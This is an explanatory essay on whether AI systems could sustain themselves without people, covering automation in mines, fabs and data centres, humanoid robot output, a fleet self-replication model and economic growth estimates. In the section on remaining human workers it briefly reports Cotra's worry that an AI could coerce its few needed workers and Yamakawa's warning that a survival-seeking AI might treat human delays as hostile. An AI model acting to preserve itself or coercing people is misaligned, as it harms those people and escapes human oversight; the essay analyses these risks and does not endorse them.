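### Mines, fabs and data centres

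Mining is automated in some places and hardly at all in others. At several large iron ore mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks carry the ore while staff in Perth, well over 1,000 kilometres away, monitor them. People at the mine still repair the trucks, change their tyres and load explosives into the blast holes. An open pit with wide roads and one main product suits this kind of automation much better than a narrow underground mine does.

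In a modern fab, overhead vehicles carry wafers in sealed boxes from one machine to the next, and software chooses the route. Few people need to touch a wafer, yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Lee suspects that most routine tasks in fabs are already automated and that people are there largely because machines break down. If he is right, the remaining work is mostly repair and troubleshooting, which are harder to automate than carrying boxes. Much of that work also depends on tacit knowledge.

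Data centres need the fewest people for what they do. A large one may have a few hundred staff or fewer, who replace failed parts, install servers and maintain the power and cooling. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of more than 800 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. A data centre can therefore run for some time with nobody inside, but Microsoft's container made no repairs and drew its power from the shore.

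Across all these workplaces, machines do much of the regular work while people install, inspect and repair them. The number of robots in a factory is therefore a poor guide to whether it could run without people. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, offers a better test, which is how far output would fall if all the people left. Today it would fall by 100 percent in every major industry. A combine harvester, for example, greatly increases what a farmer can do, but it would harvest nothing without people to run the farm.

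Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely carry on without people. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. A self-sufficient AI population needs adequacy across the whole AI production chain, with enough output to grow. It could reach this while people were still far better than machines at many jobs. Cotra expects that it will be hard to tell when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to machines that could barely do it. The same should be true of a mine or a chip factory.

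### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid robots attract attention because industry already has tools, stairs and door handles made for the human body. In principle, a humanoid could take over many different jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies sold in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. This count included only autonomous robots for industrial and professional services, and excluded consumer and military models. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) gives about 16,000. The Chinese company Unitree alone shipped more than 5,500 that year, according to the prospectus quoted in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws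 spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

Production then grew quickly. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and more than 16,000 in the third quarter. It expected over 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 looks high by comparison, unless the bank counts more kinds of robot.

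Few of these robots do the jobs that keep industry running. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies that used them to collect training data. Carmakers were testing them in small numbers, from single robots to tens. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the growth in late 2026 came from robots that guide visitors or serve customers in theme parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint's analyst said that humanoids in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. But humanoids from AgiBot, the largest maker, do load machines and assemble products at some electronics and car-parts companies.

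Humanoid robot prices have fallen steeply. ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives Unitree's average selling price as 593,000 yuan (about $87,000) in 2023 and 167,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. But the average cost of making one fell only about 15 percent, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200, so most of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin. The cheapest humanoids now sell for less than 10,000 yuan, but these are consumer products unsuited to work such as repairing a power station.

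A humanoid robot's working life is much less clear than its price. The American company Figure AI reported in 2026 that several of its robots had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in, according to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026). This shows the robots could keep doing one job, but 200 hours is only five weeks of a human worker's shifts, and it doesn't show when the robots would wear out. Statisticians commonly assume that conventional industrial arms last about 12 years, but that figure may not apply to humanoids, because the arms are bolted to the floor, draw power from a cable and don't fall over.

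### Brains or bodies

When Cotra and Lee discussed why humanoid robots are not yet very useful, Cotra leaned towards blaming the AI that controls them more than their bodies. She thinks self-driving cars had the same problem. A car's wheels and brakes worked long before any software could drive it safely. If she is right about robots, better software would make existing robots useful, and the question would become how many more the world needed.

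Lee thinks robot bodies are also a long way from good enough. A human hand can move in many ways and is packed with touch sensors. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and as he understands it, this is harder for a robot than dancing, even though dancing looks impressive.

Collier, the moderator, brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. As she summarised it, human touch is so complex that robots lack even the sensors to record the signals behind dexterity. If so, training on more videos of people's hands won't help enough, because a video shows how the fingers move but not what they feel. Even doing up a button is hard with numb fingers. Brooks's argument connects the two sides of the dispute, since a poor body would also deprive the brain of the data it needs to learn.

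Collier also gave the usual reply to Brooks, that a robot hand might make up for a poor sense of touch with infrared or other sensors. Self-driving cars also see less well than people in some respects, but they have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Companies are also trying to build better robot skin. AgiLink, spun off from AgiBot, makes a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. This is the company's own description, and it does not show that the sensors detect as much as skin does.

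Researchers can test a robot's body separately from its software by having a person control it remotely. If the person can do a job this way, the body is good enough for that job and the software needs to improve. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University demonstrated Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot that operators used to cook and clean, though it had only simple two-fingered grippers. This favours Cotra's view for many tasks. But the work was slow, and kitchens have little in common with the inside of a lithography machine.

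The software has also improved. In 2025 Google DeepMind showed robots that coped when someone slightly disturbed their surroundings, which Cotra took as a sign of progress towards general-purpose control. The same year, the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. By May 2026 FANUC had shipped more than 1,000 robots for uses that involve this kind of AI, according to FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* (2026). In China, robots made by Galbot have moved from a trial to daily work in pharmacies, where they find and handle a changing range of products around the clock. These robots are more flexible than earlier ones, but each still works within a fairly narrow setting.

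Lee's other objection would apply even if robots had perfect software and hands. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades with the right inputs, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Unitree now sells robots for less than a million dollars, but lower prices don't solve the problems of battery life and repair. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that people still had to maintain them for a thin profit.

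This is fair evidence that useful robots spread slowly in a market where they compete with people. It is weaker evidence about whether robots could sustain themselves. Without people, what matters is whether a robot does more work in its life than it takes to build another robot, and a robot too expensive to replace a delivery driver might still do that.

### When a fleet of robots can sustain itself

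A simple model makes the second comparison exact. Suppose that a robot lasts L working hours and spends a share r of them repairing itself and other robots. Suppose also that building a new robot takes m robot-hours, including all the work in the supply chain, from digging the ore to making the chips. The fleet can sustain itself only if

(1 − r) × L > m

The left side is the useful work a robot does in its life, and the right side is the work needed to replace it. For example, if L = 5,000 hours, r = 0.2 and m = 2,000 hours, the robot does 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 hours of useful work. That is enough to build two more robots, so the fleet meets the condition. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a fleet that builds itself.

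| Value | In the example | The fleet fails, if nothing else changes, at |
|---|---|---|
| Working life, L | 5,000 hours | 2,500 hours or less |
| Work to build a robot, m | 2,000 robot-hours | 4,000 robot-hours or more |
| Share of time spent on repairs, r | 20 percent | 60 percent or more |

The fleet could still replace itself if any one of these values were wrong by a wide margin, but smaller errors in several of them can together make it shrink. If a robot lasts 4,000 hours and spends 30 percent of that time on repairs, it has 2,800 hours left for useful work. If building a new robot takes 2,900 hours, the fleet slowly shrinks.

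The robots also have to look after everything else the AI needs, such as power stations, data centres and roads. If this takes a further share s of their time, the condition becomes (1 − r − s) × L > m. In the example, s has to stay below 40 percent. A large AI population with few robots could therefore fail even if each robot were good at building others.

Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out within a week, so the robot has to go back to the factory. He thinks nobody could make money from such a robot. In the model, the result depends on how much work the repair takes. A robot that works 20 hours a day puts in 140 hours a week, and 60 percent of that is 84 hours. If making and fitting a new motor takes ten robot-hours, the fleet can keep running despite a breakdown every week. If the breakdown means scrapping the whole robot, the robot lasts only 140 working hours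 and the fleet fails by a huge margin. Lee's emphasis on repair therefore seems right, but frequent repairs are manageable if each takes little work.

Unitree's costs give a very rough estimate of m. If the entire 62,200 yuan ultimately paid for labour at 30 yuan an hour, roughly a Chinese factory wage, it would buy about 2,100 hours. The true number may be lower, because some of the money goes to profits and rent. But these are hours of human work. Robots that worked half as fast as people would need about 4,100 hours, and the fleet in the example would fail. Unitree's robots are also fairly light, and one built for heavy industrial work would take more labour to make.

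The estimate is also weak because m depends on the scale of the surrounding economy. A researcher quoted by ECNS says that more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gears, can come from the supply chain for electric cars. Factories make these parts cheaply because they make them for millions of cars. If the people who buy the cars were gone, the robots would have to run the same factories for a much smaller output, and each part would take more work, especially if the fleet of robots were small.

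If robots cannot do one essential step in making a robot, m is in effect infinite, however long the robots last. The model therefore assumes an answer to whether machines can take over the last few jobs, the question on which Cotra and Lee differ most.

### How many people would still be needed

Machines will probably need fewer people before they can do without them. Cotra guesses that they need tens of millions today. She asked Lee to imagine an industry with millions of robots and a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs, as workers in highly automated factories now pick things up and put them down.

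Lee did not find this plausible. He expected companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and pay a person to do the rest, because this is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. A robot bolted to the floor can assemble parts all day if someone brings it the parts. The leftover tasks are spread across the world. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work that the machines can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. Lee was not sure whether all this would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people, but he was confident that thousands would not be enough.

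A hypothetical example shows how location matters. Suppose the AI production chain consists of 100,000 sites with 200 workers each, or 20 million people. If machines took over 99 percent of the work, the rest would occupy 200,000 people, or two per site. But keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five people, so covering every site would take 500,000. If each site needed both a mechanic and an electrician at all times, it would take a million. At a site with only five workers, automating 99 percent of the work might not eliminate any jobs.

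Industry could run with fewer people than this. Travelling crews can serve many sites, as they already do for wind turbines, if the repairs can wait. An AI population would also need fewer sites than the present economy has, because it could drop most of what industry makes for human consumers. Engineers can also redesign the job to remove the awkward 1 percent. Lee himself suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people might give the world's machines bigger knobs. Still, for a few thousand people to cover 100,000 sites, each would have to cover 20 or more, and some failures need fixing before anyone could get there.

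Those remaining people also matter more than their share of the work suggests. If they all died, a site where machines do 99 percent of the work would stop at the first problem that needed a person, perhaps within hours.

These workers might not need to be experts, though. Lee agreed with Cotra that an AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, and he thinks this will be possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra worries that an AI that needs only a few thousand people might not have to win over the public, because it could coerce those few thousand or find enough volunteers.

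In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) points out that people have bargaining power as long as AI depends on them, and that they might deliberately delay automation to keep it. He warns that an AI that wanted to survive could see such a delay as hostile. A delay would also be costly for the companies involved, because the automation that makes AI less dependent on people also makes chips and power cheaper.

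### The forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote that it might exist within five. Lee, whose median estimate is 50 years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20.

Cotra's forecast depends heavily on AI that improves AI. In Planned Obsolescence she guesses that AI systems will be able to continue AI research without people within the next couple of years, and that a few years later human involvement will only slow it down. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining task would then be to build enough robots and put them to work. She also thinks tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, might be used instead of ordinary robots. Lee thinks these would take much longer to develop.

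Lee draws instead on his experience reporting on machines that had to work in the real world. About ten years ago, he says, the self-driving cars of the company now called Waymo handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99 percent. Even now that the technology works, the company will need years to build enough cars and win approval in enough places. For humanoids, Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body and a fleet of 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

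That last estimate is closer to Cotra's than their forecasts suggest. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, there will be about 100 million by the end of 2036, assuming none wear out. That is ten years, the short end of Lee's range. When Cotra asked whether such a trend should be extrapolated once it is clear, Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows. But he does not think today's humanoids are the prototype to start counting from, or that anyone can predict when humanoids will become durable enough. So they disagree more about when there will be a good robot than about how fast factories can multiply it.

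Yamakawa's estimate is later still. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, though human help could make it much quicker. He used ChatGPT to help list 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, such as self-repair, energy supply and self-replication. He then asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each, from solvable within a few years to problems that may take over a century. The estimate carries little weight as a forecast, because the ratings reflected common opinion as of 2024 and nobody checked them against the actual jobs in a mine or a fab.

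Cotra and Lee agree on much of what would change their minds in the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. She also wants to know whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robot control made no progress, she would expect this route to take longer. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easily people can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing".

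Cotra and Lee differ over specialised machines. Cotra would count as progress any automation that takes over more of the AI production chain, whether it uses a humanoid or a robot arm bolted to the floor. If she is right, surveys of fabs and power plants should show people doing fewer of the tasks each year. Lee would take many new robot arms and few humanoids as a sign that companies are automating the easy 99 percent of the work and keeping people for the rest. He would be more impressed if employers began directly replacing a growing share of their workers with humanoids, which he thinks could lead to full automation after a decade or so.

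By these standards, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Humanoid shipments roughly tripled, the kind of rise Lee said would change his view. But most of the new robots entertain, guide or serve people, and how often they break down and what it takes to repair them are still largely unknown. Yaskawa's factory and the spread of AI-controlled robot arms count in Cotra's favour by her own test, but Lee also expects such developments in a world that still needs people.

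## How fast machines could multiply and adapt

An AI population can multiply by copying its software onto existing computers, or by building more computers, robots and factories. Copying software is far faster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second network link could deliver in 80 seconds. Making the chips to run another copy takes about three months, even in an existing fab.

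The copied model does nothing until it reaches a computer with enough memory and power, just as a virus can reproduce only inside a cell. Viruses multiply quickly because the cell has already done the slow work of building the machinery they use. In *Microbial Record-Breakers*, May (2023) reports that a single infection with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, can produce 100 billion virus particles within a couple of days. An AI that had filled every chip it could reach would have to stop multiplying unless it shrank its software or got more chips. Its copies could help build those chips, whereas virus particles can't make more host cells.

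AI models have had rising success rates in tests of some of the skills they would need to replicate themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has been trained, but would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after developing a perfect one.

### The growth rate of a robot fleet

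A fleet of robots can replace itself if (1 − r) × L > m, where r is the share of time spent on repairs, L is a robot's working life and m is the number of robot-hours it takes to build another robot. These three values also determine how fast the fleet grows.

In each hour, a robot does 1 − r hours of useful work. If all of that goes into building robots, each robot adds (1 − r)/m of a new one per hour. Meanwhile, a fraction 1/L of the fleet wears out. The growth rate per hour is the difference:

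g = (1 − r)/m − 1/L

With the earlier example of r = 0.2, m = 2,000 hours and L = 5,000 hours, this gives

g = 0.8/2,000 − 1/5,000 = 0.0004 − 0.0002 = 0.0002

The fleet grows by 0.02 percent an hour, so it doubles in about 3,470 hours (ln 2 / 0.0002), or 144 days of continuous work.

| Change to the example | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 144 days |
| Building a robot takes 1,000 robot-hours | 48 days |
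| Building a robot takes 3,000 robot-hours | 433 days |
| Robots last 10,000 hours | 96 days |
| Repairs take 40 percent of the time | 289 days |
| Robots work 20 hours a day | 173 days |

The term 1/L applies only if robots are equally likely to fail at any age. If every robot instead lasted exactly 5,000 hours, the fleet would double in about 90 days, because most robots in a growing fleet are young.

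The formula's main weakness is that it includes only robots. If the lathes, furnaces and fabs already run all day, twice as many robots can't produce twice as much with them, so the factories have to double too. An estimate for a whole industry therefore has to include the work of building factories, mines and power stations.

### Two estimates for a whole economy

Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that copy themselves without human help. The robots have today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, but they have to build their factories from scratch. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would first double in about a year, rather than a month or a decade. One appendix gives a slower final figure of "a few years".

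They expect the real process to start near the faster end of their range, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The faster examples are encouraging for the early stages, but those industries drew steel, machines and workers from a much larger, slowly growing economy. Once robots made up most of the economy, they would have nothing larger to draw on.

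Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster, because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. They had no trustworthy data for robots, so they estimated from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose the number of robots initially doubles once a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... adds up to six, so the number of robots would become infinite after six years.

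Growth would reach physical limits long before that. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. At that number, the doubling time would be a few days by their conservative calculation and less than a second by their aggressive one. No factory could work that fast, so learning curves from past industries are a poor guide to growth on that scale.

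Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, used much more detailed data. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One entry, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. Binder added figures for how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method that goes back to von Neumann:

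x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each of 398 industries. Ax is the part they use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. Nothing is left for people to consume.

Suppose an industry needs 75 cents' worth of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, and spends 50 cents of that dollar on materials and 5 cents on replacement equipment. The remaining 45 cents can buy more equipment, so the growth rate is g = 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 a year, and the industry doubles in about 14 months.

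Binder calculated a rate of 0.61 a year for the American economy if labour were free and plants kept their present hours. He then made his assumptions less favourable in several steps, charging $30,000 for each robot, with computing power to match a human brain, and adding more expensive mining and energy, delays in building and delivery, and finally a share of output for people.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with today's hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
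|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Data from other industrial countries give similar growth rates. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the economy could double in four to eight months with methods that industry already uses or has used before. Machines don't need offices, and cheap equipment that soon wears out makes sense when the economy will be much larger in a few years. Old types of steel mill would also be attractive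 again, since they used more workers but less machinery. This estimate assumes that AI eliminates all delays from permits and other regulation.

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and too little of what the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls "the stuff that makes stuff". In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Total output would take several years to double for the first time.

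The calculation assumes full automation, so it gives no evidence about whether or when robots will be able to do every job. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since Lee could accept every number in the table and still expect to wait 50 years for it to apply.

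### Bacteria, insects and factories

| What doubles | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, if computers are free | Minutes | Arithmetic |
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a very fast-growing bacterium | About 10 minutes | Growth in the laboratory |
| *E. coli* in nutrient broth | About 20 minutes | Growth in the laboratory |
| The fastest algae | A couple of hours | Growth in good conditions |
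| Fruit flies | Days | Growth in ideal conditions |
| The robot fleet in the example | 144 days | Illustrative values |
| A fully automated economy, according to Binder | About a year | Input-output tables |
| Self-copying robots, according to Davidson and Hadshar | A year to a few years | Rough estimate |
| The world's robots, most recently | Six years | Robots in use |

The figure for *Vibrio* is based on The Climate Biotech Podcast, which describes it as growing roughly twice as fast as *E. coli*. *E. coli* doubles about 26,000 times as fast as Binder's economy. Size accounts for some of the difference, because a small object has more surface for its weight, so it can take in materials faster, and those materials have less distance to travel. One reader of Binder's series estimated, more crudely, that a self-copying machine shop would double in about five weeks if everything in it were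 a fifth of the normal size.

The comparison with *E. coli* in broth favors the bacteria, because the broth contains ready-made amino acids and other building blocks. Fruit flies also live on food that other organisms made. Algae are a better match for an economy that starts with ore and sunlight, since they build themselves from light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals. But as the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, algae can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

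Davidson and Hadshar chose fruit flies because the flies have brains and can respond to what they sense. They take this as proof that something with a brain can double in days. But it is proof only for things made of cells, and gives no reason to think that a steel mill could do the same.

### What could slow the growth

A machine economy might stall because it lacks one small thing. For example, if machines do a share x of all work and people have to do the rest, the same number of people can support at most 1/(1 − x) times as much output as they could without machines. With 95 percent of the work automated, output can grow at most 20-fold.

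*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, an essay by a manufacturing engineer, argues that this limit applies only while the automated industries depend on the others. Automated mines and factories that supplied one another could grow without more doctors or lawyers, and would trade for the few things they couldn't make, such as semiconductors. A commenter objected that almost every product is within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a self-sufficient group of industries would have to be as large as the economy of a big country. The engineer agreed that it would be very big, but thought it could be much smaller than all of today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers.

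Neither of them had measured it. Semiconductors are also an awkward exception for an AI population, since it needs them more than any other "vitamin" part, meaning a part the machines can't make themselves.

Binder has another answer to the 20-fold limit. If people still had to do one task in 20, those who had lost their other work could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. That would take more than four doublings, by which time AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This is a good reply as long as people are alive and willing to work. If they had all died, nobody would do those tasks, and output would stop. So Binder's reply supports the case for rapid growth much more than the case for self-sufficient AI.

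The calculation also can't show that a fab has run out of one irreplaceable product, such as the mirrors in an EUV machine, because the input-output tables add up each industry's many products in dollars. Binder leaves out foreign trade too, so in effect he assumes that American industry could make everything it now imports.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips account for only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions, and that building more capacity can make up for long delivery times. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry. In the fourth part, he says chips and robots could plausibly hold growth back more than energy does. ASML's difficulty in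 quickly raising its output supports the reader's view. Older chips, which don't need EUV machines, would be easier to produce in large numbers.

Construction takes time whatever the budget. If new equipment starts work only after a delay of T years, an economy that would otherwise grow at the rate a grows at

g = a × e^(−gT)

With a = 0.8 and a delay of six months, g is about 0.59. Making the economy ten times as productive, so that a = 8, raises g only about fourfold, to about 2.4. Delays therefore matter more in economies that could otherwise grow faster.

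Binder replies that construction delays still don't prevent rapid growth. Materials arrive throughout a building project, so on average they wait for only about half of it. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its factory in Shanghai in 168 days. If every building took as long as TSMC's factory in Arizona, materials would wait roughly two years on average. Even then, Binder's estimate of the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, and the economy would double in about 17 months.

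Ore gets poorer as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, which needs roughly three times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are bound inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a tenfold rise in the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate by 0.02 a year. Aluminium, which is far more plentiful, can also replace copper in most wiring.

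Energy is a tighter limit. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, according to Binder, and burning coal instead would do great damage to the climate. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, his estimate of the growth rate drops to 0.45 a year. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought Davidson and Hadshar might have set the shortest possible doubling time for a solar-powered factory much too low. Solar panels can't multiply faster than they generate the energy needed to build more, which Binder calculates takes about 1.6 years with present technology. He also designed a thin plastic panel that would last only a year. A power system built around it could double in ten days to a month, even allowing for the factories. But some of its components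 are unproven. Companies have not yet used its solar cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested its battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours.

Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. After six doublings it would use nearly 1,300, or 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If this came from nuclear power, it would warm the planet about two-thirds as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Heat would therefore limit how large the machine economy could get, but it would hardly affect the first few doublings.

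Governments could also forbid or delay the growth. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that refused would fall behind one that allowed it. This argument is plausible for robot factories but less so for chips, because the Dutch government already restricts where ASML can sell its EUV machines.

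### How machines and living things adapt

A population keeps growing only if it can cope with changes in its supplies or surroundings. Bacteria that can't cope using their existing genes have to rely on mutation and selection.

In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues filmed bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic on a sheet of jelly the size of a small table. They added the antibiotic in bands, weak near the ends and strong in the middle, and put *E. coli* at the ends. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. Then a rare mutant grew into the next band, and its descendants filled it. Within about ten days, bacteria were growing at 1,000 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. The bacteria needed no new equipment, but each improvement had to wait for a chance mutation, and cells without the right mutations stayed behind.

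Engineers can look for the cause of a problem and change every machine at once, without waiting for a new generation. In May 2018 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* found that Tesla's Model 3 car needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, which was unusually far. Tesla changed the brake software and sent it over the internet to cars already on the road. About a week later, the magazine's car stopped in 133 feet without any new parts.

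An update like this works only if the hardware can do better. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong because a table etched into the chip had missing entries. Programmers could write software that avoided the fault, but nobody could correct the chips. Intel offered to replace them, which it could do because its fabs were running, and set aside $475 million for the cost. A machine population with a flawed chip and no working fab would have to keep using it.

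Identical machines also fail together. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. At many companies, technicians had to go to each computer and delete a file by hand. If a similar update disabled every robot in a population without people, there would be nobody to repair them.

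Living things that are copies of one another have this problem too. Banana growers propagate their plants from cuttings, and in the first half of the twentieth century a soil fungus destroyed plantations of the Gros Michel, then the main export variety. In a more varied population, some plants might have resisted it.

Updating a few machines at a time and running several different designs could protect a machine population. Software is easy to vary because copying it takes minutes, but hardware is harder. A second type of motor or chip needs its own parts and perhaps its own tools, which makes the parts list longer and the smallest self-sufficient industry larger.

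## Machines made with living or molecular parts

Since a cell's ribosomes can make nearly any protein, a machine intelligence might do without much of the industrial chain by borrowing biology's methods or using living cells. Cotra and Lee both took this possibility seriously in their debate. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This could happen before a full robot industry exists, and she finds it hard to justify a very low probability for it.

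Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Building a finger that heals after a cut may likewise require a technology quite unlike steel and plastic, which Lee thinks could take decades to develop.

Living parts could replace chips in an AI's computing, or robots and factories in its manufacturing. Cotra is referring to manufacturing, but a company already sells machines that compute with living neurons.

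### Neurons on chips

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a culture of brain cells on a chip covered with electrodes. The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Each chip held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*. A computer ran a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the location and frequency of the stimulation signalled the ball's position. The activity of neurons elsewhere on the chip moved the paddle up or down.

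Hitting a ball is not in itself rewarding to neurons in a dish, so the team used predictability as feedback. They gave the culture a brief, regular burst of stimulation after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. After a miss, the ball also restarted in a random direction. Friston, one of the team, had predicted from his free energy principle that the neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

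In 20-minute sessions, both the mouse and the human cultures made more hits in a row after the first five minutes than during them. Chips without cells did not improve. Neither did cultures that received no information about the ball, or cultures that could sense the ball but received no feedback after a miss. A simulated paddle that moved at random travelled further than the neurons' paddle but did not improve either, so extra movement doesn't explain the result.

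This is good evidence of very modest learning. Kagan and colleagues counted any rally of more than three hits as long. In the three-day experiment, the cultures did not improve significantly from one day to the next, so there is no sign that they built a lasting skill. The "sentience" in the title means responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, which is a much weaker claim than saying the cultures have experiences.

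*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares cultures of living neurons with deep reinforcement learning programs, which use neural networks that learn by trial and error. The cultures did better when the programs had only as much practice as a culture gets in real time. That would be an advantage for a robot that had to learn from a few expensive mistakes. It matters less in a simulated game, because a computer can play thousands of rounds while a culture plays one.

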